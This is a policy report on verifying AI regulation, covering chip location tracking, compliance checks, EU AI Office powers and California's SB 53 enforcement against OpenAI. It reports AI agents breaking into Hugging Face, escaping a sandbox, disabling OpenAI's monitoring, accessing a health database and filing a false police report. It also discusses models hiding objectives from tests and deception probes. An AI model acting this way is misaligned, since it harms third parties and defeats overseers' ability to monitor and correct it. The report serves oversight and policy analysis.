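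The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a timing difference of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its key and putting it in another device near the server.

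Smugglers can also disconnect a chip. Suppose that in a typical month, 500 of a country's 100,000 registered chips stop responding because of faults or maintenance, and another 50 because they have been smuggled. Inspectors would have to trace all 550 to find out which 50 had been smuggled. A location rule therefore needs to state how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must account for it.

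A chip can also stay in a permitted country, where it would pass every location check, while someone in China uses it over the internet. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this with chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate version. Supporters present it mainly as a measure against smuggling. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which were then Nvidia's most advanced.

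The bill became more flexible during 2025. The original Senate version gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A July draft published by the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted several methods:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic certifications by an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips
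- signal-delay checks through a trusted server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

The August version, from the House Rules Committee (2025), gave the department up to a year to require location verification using technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect.

Allowing a choice of methods protects companies from having to do something impossible, but some methods are much weaker than others. If inspectors visit once a year, someone could move a chip the day after a visit and go unnoticed for almost a year. A daily signal check would reveal the move much sooner. A certification relies on the word of a company that may have sold or rented out the chips, so outsiders can hardly verify it. A drafter could keep the choice of methods but require each one to detect a missing chip within, say, 30 days.

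On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the House's final version, which Congress was on track to pass within days, included the Chip Security Act. According to a former White House official cited in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), the package would also require the Commerce Department to demand licences for remote access to AI chips. Licensing remote access would cover part of what location checks miss.

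The White House's AI Action Plan had already recommended in July 2025 that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using location features in advanced chips. The department's export-control bureau can now use location records from Nvidia's software in its audits. The department has also issued its own rules on remote access.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond when MIT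 Technology Review asked about his account. Both statements could be partly right, since timing a signal is much easier than catching a smuggler who has studied the system.

Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its systems weighed nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he wrote in his testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

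Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will make it compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing on AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing. It also didn't say how many chips it has sold, so 100,000 could be a small share. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's two newest chip families support, according to Voltgrid News.

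This shows that large-scale tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but not how well it works against people who are trying to cheat. A regulator could test that fairly cheaply by placing 200 chips in known data centres and hiring a team to move, disconnect or impersonate half of them without telling the people who run the checks. If the checks detected all 100, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 3% of similar attempts. It would also learn how many of the other 100 chips had set off false alarms. The regulator would need to run a new trial whenever smugglers found a new method.

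### Verifying what chips are doing

Verifying a rule on how companies use chips requires more than knowing where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects, defined as those using thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that chips did the work their operators declared, and that operators left nothing out, either at a known data centre or at a hidden one.

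Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 segments and saves the model after each. Inspectors choose 30 at random, rerun them with the declared data and compare the results with the saved models. If the company faked 100 segments, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of rerunning at least one of them, while repeating only 3% of the work. But someone could design data or code to fool the comparison, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

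To look for undeclared work, inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computing from its power use and compare it with the declared total. But even a small percentage error in the estimate can hide a lot of work. If a data centre can do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a few months and the estimate could be off by 10%, the operator could secretly train a model at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

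Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people:

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain and companies may need to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and look for work that the operator didn't declare | Technicians could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
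| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors estimate total computing and rerun samples on chips they trust | Engineers still have to solve technical problems, make the sensors and build the trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies (three layers) | People reveal violations, or spies find them | Available soonest, but nobody knows how effective they would be |

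The study concludes that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that operators could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. It is based on existing research and interviews with 18 experts, and it describes plausible designs rather than results from working systems. A lawmaker in 2026 could therefore fund trials of workload checks, but would have little basis for requiring them in every data centre.

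A regulator can check companies in its own country more easily than a country can check a rival. It can enter buildings, demand records and prosecute false statements, so it may not need equipment that could withstand a hostile government. Even then, confirming that a model stayed below a limit on computing operations or on a weapons test score would not show that the limit was set at the right level. Baker and colleagues leave the question of where to set limits to other research.

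Better checks could also let governments loosen some rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. A hospital in a restricted country could then buy chips it can't get today. This would reduce one of the unseen losses that critics of regulation worry about, but only if governments relaxed their bans.

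### Whether tracking leads to locks

A chip has to respond to a signal for its location to be checked, but it doesn't need to accept a command to slow down or stop. The July and August 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act required location verification but not a remote shut-off.

Critics still have some reason to expect locks later. The original Senate bill planned a second phase with stronger protections, and Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips. The system would verify a chip's licence before the chip could connect. Someone who objects only to locks could reasonably oppose tracking too if they think tracking makes Foster's proposal more likely to succeed.

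In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and back doors into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who gained control of a universal shut-off could disable hospitals' computers as well as smugglers'. Foreign customers may also avoid American chips if they suspect that the US government can turn them off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied there were any. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder but wouldn't remove the weakness from the chip.

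Some people fear that restrictions would spread to ordinary computers. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this in response to Plan A, a proposal for regulating AI chips. One did not want home computers to run software that controls what their owners may do. Others pointed out that graphics and AI use much of the same mathematics, and that chips now found only in data centres may eventually be cheap enough for home use. Defenders replied that AI chips are already specialised, and that a law could regulate those while leaving a wide margin between them and the chips in ordinary computers.

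One reader predicted that manufacturers would design chips just outside any threshold, and that regulators would then expand the threshold. This has already happened with export controls. After the United States restricted chips with very fast connections in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, the government changed the rules to cover those versions too. The new rules still concerned powerful chips rather than ordinary laptops, but this shows that a numerical threshold in a chip law may need frequent revision.

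A law can require tracking without permitting locks. It could prohibit the location mechanism from accepting any command that slows or stops a chip, and let independent engineers inspect the software to check that it complies. It could also exempt chips below a stated speed and require a public review of that threshold every two years, so that the threshold keeps pace with home computers. Some critics would still worry that a future Congress might remove these limits, but that would require another law.

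## Checking whether a company has complied

Most of the evidence about an AI model is inside the company that built it, unlike a chip's response time, which a server in another city can measure. If a law required models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, a company could report a 97% refusal rate from a test that nobody else saw. Outsiders have five main ways to check such a claim, listed here from least to most independent of the company.

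| Channel | What it can reveal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company promised, and the results it chose to disclose | None |
| Incident reports | Failures in real use that tests missed | The company's logs, and its judgement about which events count |
| Whistleblowers | Results or events that the company left out | An employee who knows and is willing to talk |
| Paid auditors | Whether the company did what it promised | Unredacted documents, staff and sometimes the model |
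| The regulator's own evaluation | How the model behaves on questions the company has never seen | The model, possibly including its weights |

### What California leaves to companies

SB 53 relies mostly on published reports and incident reports. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues calls this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies choose their own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, and government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

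Verification is less developed than the rules themselves. Singer and colleagues say California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They expect the state's early decisions, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape how it manages risk for years.

At a minimum, an outsider with the company's records should be able to tell whether it kept each promise in its framework. Many frameworks don't meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies, concluded that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account. Wording that leaves decisions to the company's discretion limits what a regulator can verify, and companies often put off specifying what they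 will do.

California could measure how vague companies' promises are without dictating what they promise. Two reviewers would read the same framework and records, then separately mark each promise as kept or broken. If they agreed on only 15 of 40 promises, the other 25 would probably be too vague to enforce. SB 53's penalties for broken promises encourage companies to write loosely, but publishing the count would give them a reason to write more precisely.

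### What counts as a serious incident

A company has to report an incident only if it fits the legal definition. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53's "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

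The same event can therefore be reportable in Europe but not in California, or the reverse:

| Hypothetical event | SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers, and nobody is hurt | No, unless it also deceived its developer or caused a catastrophe | Perhaps, if it copied personal data or did serious damage |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Not on the Act's own list, but the Code of Practice adds serious security breaches |
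| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | Probably not | Yes, if it led to the death "directly or indirectly" |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |

The first row resembles a real case. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, later complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

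Agreeing on a definition can take years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The institute argues that whether rules can be enforced depends on defining such terms precisely.

Definitions based on single events also miss harm that builds up. If a chatbot held ten million conversations a day and reinforced a user's delusions in one of every 100,000, it would do so 100 times a day. Each case might be too mild to report. A law could address this by requiring a report whenever a measured rate passes a stated level, although people would first have to agree on how to measure it.

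A broader definition would produce more reports than a small office could investigate. Officials could rank them by whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies' models may have the same fault. They would then investigate a trick that gets past the safeguards of every major chatbot before a more damaging fault that one company had already fixed.

Companies may also hold back information that could be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that sharing safety information becomes much less valuable if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. The warning is about voluntary sharing, and the Forum's members would benefit from lighter penalties, but the same fear could discourage a company from reporting a near miss. A law could penalise late and missing reports but bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed near-miss report against the company that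 filed it.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a bad test result that the company left out of every report. But if only five people saw the result, the company has a good chance of working out who revealed it, even if they did so anonymously.

Legal protection may not cover all five. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The law's specific protections are for employees who work on these risks, so an engineer in another department who comes across the result may have to rely on other laws. Of the frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act was one of two without whistleblower protection.

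The EU accepts reports from more people. The AI Office runs a secure reporting tool for anyone working with a provider and a separate channel for businesses that build products on a provider's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those businesses can notice faults that the provider's staff don't see.

If a company's framework is precise, an employee can show that the company promised a test and skipped it. This addresses the doubt of Krishnan, who was unsure what employees would blow the whistle on.

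### Paid auditors

California adopted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. They mainly regulate auditors, and neither requires a developer to hire one, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, with the criteria for approving them due by May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone later sues an audited company, a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029.

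Governor Newsom has also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies. Until California acts, Illinois's yearly audits will be the main test of mandatory auditing in the United States.

An auditor can compare a company's private records with its public promises, which readers of the published reports can't do. The main weakness is that an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging companies for the audits.

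Strict independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but a ban on anyone with industry ties would exclude many people who know how to check compliance.

### The AI Office's powers

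The EU has gone furthest in letting a regulator check a model itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use three connected powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- **Documents.** Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A provider can face a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer.
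- **Evaluations.** Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.
- **Measures.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's own commitments legally binding.

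The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If the Commission never has time to run evaluations, it can't request these measures.

In July, the Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may ask for a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep their questions secret.

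When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

Few outside testers have ever had this much access, so the bigger constraint is a lack of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced. It notes that the Commission team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. The scientific panel's 60 experts can help, but only as advisers.

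A shortage of staff can weaken even a compulsory evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, which would be more likely if it had too few evaluators.

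### Who defined the terms

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. Most enforcement runs through the Code of Practice, which lets companies decide much of what counts as relevant and how to describe it, so choices about values can look like technical details.

One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. The model sometimes refused a task, so testers couldn't tell whether it could do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice. If a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and refuses 50, its score is 80% with refusals counted as successes, 60% with them left out and 30% with them counted as failures. A company could choose whichever method keeps its model below the company's own threshold.

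Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Each company would have to state and explain its decision at each point, but would be free to decide as it liked. The office could then compare companies and challenge those whose decisions were unusual. This would be cheap, though companies might respond with stock phrases. For a choice such as how to count refusals, the office could require companies to report the score under every reasonable method.

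Her complaint applies less to the office's own evaluations, since the office can choose the questions and scoring. But a high score doesn't by itself show a breach. If the company's framework set a lenient threshold, the office has to show that the threshold was unacceptable, which is much harder than showing that the company exceeded it.

### What tests of behaviour can't show

Even unlimited testing may not settle some questions. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe, but that tests and red-teaming show only what a model does while someone is testing it. A model that hides an objective during the test can leave the same record as one that never had any, so they conclude that a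 clean record can't rule out a hidden objective.

Some researchers say the missing evidence of compliance is inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that appears when the model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Activation patching changes part of that internal activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Testers can also compare the model before and after safety training to see what changed. Outside evaluators seldom have the access needed to run these tests.

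With those error rates, a probe can guide an investigation but can't prove that a model was deceptive. If 10 answers in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 100 honest answers.

Real models sometimes reveal hidden objectives in tests, so the argument about tests fully holds only for a model that hides its objective perfectly. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and half of such models would reveal it in the test, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If only one in 100 would reveal it, the chance falls only to 9.9%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for a given model, but the second becomes more plausible as models get better at recognising tests.

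Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what laws require is weaker. SB 53, for example, doesn't require companies to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law without giving outsiders a way to check the underlying claim. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the original texts. They also say that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

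The argument also does not apply to modest claims. The paper accepts that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure bias and other narrow properties. A regulator can verify that a model refused 290 of 300 listed requests, but not that it would never help a terrorist. Seth and Sankarapu similarly recommend that legal texts state what each kind of evidence can establish.

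### Safety cases

Requiring a safety case is one way to make a company explain how its evidence supports its conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

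A company might claim that its chatbot will answer at most one in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. Its evidence is two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100. A reviewer can see from this argument, but not from a table of test scores, that the claim assumes the filters fail independently (1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000). If the company trained both filters on the same examples, they may miss the same requests, and the true figure could be close to one in 100.

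Feakins and colleagues think current safety cases for frontier AI use too little of the method that other industries follow. Engineers in those industries start the safety argument when they design a system and revise it until the system is retired, while safety cases for AI usually concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their development and not merely because they passed a final test. The researchers also found AI safety cases that attached evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supported it.

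Safety engineers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for a company's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A regulator could counter this by paying a second team to write the strongest case against release. However, Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected a similar idea, called a "risk case".

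A safety case helps with enforcement if the company has to name the assumptions its argument depends on and report when one fails. For example, if the argument assumes that two filters fail independently, an inspector can check whether they shared training data. The final judgement that a model is "acceptably safe" still rests on a broad principle rather than a specific rule, and a safety case can't supply the missing evidence about whether a model has hidden objectives.

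### Proving that a test took place

Companies often refuse access because outsiders might leak a model's weights, while auditors want to keep their test questions secret from the company. An attestable audit addresses both concerns by running the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't see into. The company loads the model and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed record of the score and a digital fingerprint of the model, which would change if anyone altered the weights.

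Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would also examine the model's internals. The company would make a narrow claim, such as that the model refuses detailed requests for help in making biological weapons, and support it with a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The auditor would try to reproduce the evidence in an enclave within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

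Probes and smaller patching experiments are already feasible in enclaves for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seth and Sankarapu say full patching is not yet practical on frontier models with more than 405 billion parameters, because running them securely adds too much computing overhead. The method is therefore least ready for the models that frontier laws cover. Seth and Sankarapu's target for 2028 is a 72-hour audit whose certificate a company could include in its submission under the EU AI Act.

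The signed record proves only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. It doesn't show whether the test was any good, and it shows that customers are using the same model only if the company's servers produce matching fingerprints. An enclave is only as secure as the chip it runs on, and a company could still train its model to satisfy the probes. Attestable audits are most useful for settling disputes over whether a company ran the test it promised, on the version it promised, and got the result it published.

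### Using AI to judge compliance

Regulators with few staff may want a language model to read companies' reports and decide whether they satisfy a broad principle. Sarkar (2026, *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*) tested this on 168 invented advertisements for cryptocurrency investments, using two principles from Britain's financial regulator. Some advertisements broke the principle but had compliant-sounding phrases added, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The table shows how often the main AI judge, an open model with 120 billion parameters, gave the right verdict.

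| Principle | Ordinary advertisements | Advertisements with added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions must be "fair, clear and not misleading" | 96% | 92% |
| Firms must "deliver good outcomes" for customers | 74% | 27% |

On the second principle, the added phrases led the judge model to approve most of the bad advertisements. A judge model from a different family agreed with it on these cases only slightly more often than chance. Simpler software that compared the wording with examples was misled less often, but only because it couldn't interpret the added phrases, and it did no better than chance on ordinary advertisements.

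The benchmark contained only 28 advertisements with added phrases, so the 27% is probably about four correct verdicts out of 15. Sarkar alone decided the correct answers, and a model from the same family as the main judge wrote the advertisements. Newer models may well do better. But the company being checked also writes its own safety framework, and its lawyers would quickly learn which phrases sway an automated judge.

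A regulator could still use AI to find missing sections or to decide which reports people should read first. Before relying on it, the regulator should test it by adding reassuring sentences to reports that people have already rejected and counting how many the AI then approves. People should also read a random sample of the reports that the AI passes, because these will include reports from any company that has learned to fool it.

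## What happened when regulators tried to enforce

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A watchdog group has since twice accused OpenAI of breaking it, and OpenAI has denied both accusations. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, he cited two much older laws that don't mention AI.

### An "ambiguous" promise

In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk on its own scale. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such models, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. California's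 SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping a promised safeguard can break state law.

OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. That condition came from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

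On the Midas Project's reading, Bonta could prove a breach by showing that OpenAI rated the model "high" and left out the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, he would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess. The company relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy either, since a less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Whichever side had to prove the point would probably fail, so the case could be decided by which reading a court adopted.

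Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. When deciding whether to impose a penalty, however, they may interpret ambiguity in the company's favor, which would give companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely. A legislature could settle this with a one-sentence rule that the stricter of two reasonable readings applies until the company publishes a correction. The rule would pose little risk to careful companies, because SB 53 already lets them revise their frameworks. OpenAI, for example, could have added the autonomy condition to its framework before releasing the model.

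Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the claim remains an allegation.

### An incident outside the definitions

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It fell outside all four of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident:

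| What SB 53 counts | Why the break-in fell outside |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The law counts cyberattacks only above its thresholds for casualties and damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | Again, nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The law excludes tests designed to provoke this behaviour |

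The last exclusion is the least certain. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. A lawyer could argue that any deception during the evaluation still counted if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other three definitions are much less open to argument because they depend on how much harm has already happened.

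Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have been required to report it to the state but not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the break-in that he still considered the law strong. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI had not supported the law until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

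OpenAI's wording closely fits the Hugging Face incident but would miss some others. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), by four nonprofits, lists further episodes involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The table applies the wording to these episodes and to a problem that OpenAI reported in October, described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

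| Reported episode | Would OpenAI's wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent got into an Australian government healthcare database | Yes |
| An agent tried to hack a university's digital library | Probably, since the wording includes conduct that "could" succeed |
| An agent bypassed a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts | Unclear, because data that anyone can buy may not be confidential |
| An agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not, if anyone can submit a report |
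| Agents inside OpenAI disabled its monitoring | No, because no third party was involved |

A drafter could broaden the trigger to include any use of a computer or account without its owner's permission and any interference with the developer's own monitoring. Two engineers reading the same logs would usually agree on whether either had happened. The broader trigger would cover every row except perhaps the police report. It would also produce many trivial reports, which the law could let companies send as a monthly list.

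OpenAI said its own tighter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the proposal could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The legislature could reduce that risk by limiting the new duty to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI made its request with only days left in the legislative session, and Politico doubted there was time to act.

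### Twelve missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned a much more precise promise. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May to meet SB 53's requirements, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for any of them. With three releases and four categories, the reports should have listed 12 tiers.

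OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices match legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the category closest to what happened in July.

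OpenAI might still have a defence if its staff assigned the tiers privately, although SB 53 separately requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Bonta could check whether they did by asking for the 12 tiers and the dates on which staff assigned them. That is far easier than proving how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. It is also the kind of specificity Krishnan wants, although it came from the company rather than the legislature.

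SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, but if it counted every missing tier, the maximum would be $12 million. A drafter who sets an exact maximum should also define what counts as one violation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

By the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisances, but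 not SB 53.

The unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because a breach of almost any other law can count as "unlawful", a claim under it could indirectly invoke SB 53. In his summary of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and, without adequate oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. These allegations don't depend on a breach of SB 53.

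The claim that OpenAI misled the public resembles Texas's case against Pieces Technologies. OpenAI had said it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. A court can compare OpenAI's statement about constant oversight with records of who was monitoring the tests.

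The nuisance claim is broader and harder to predict. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as clean air or a clear road. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state had stretched the concept too far. A California court could rule either way on AI testing.

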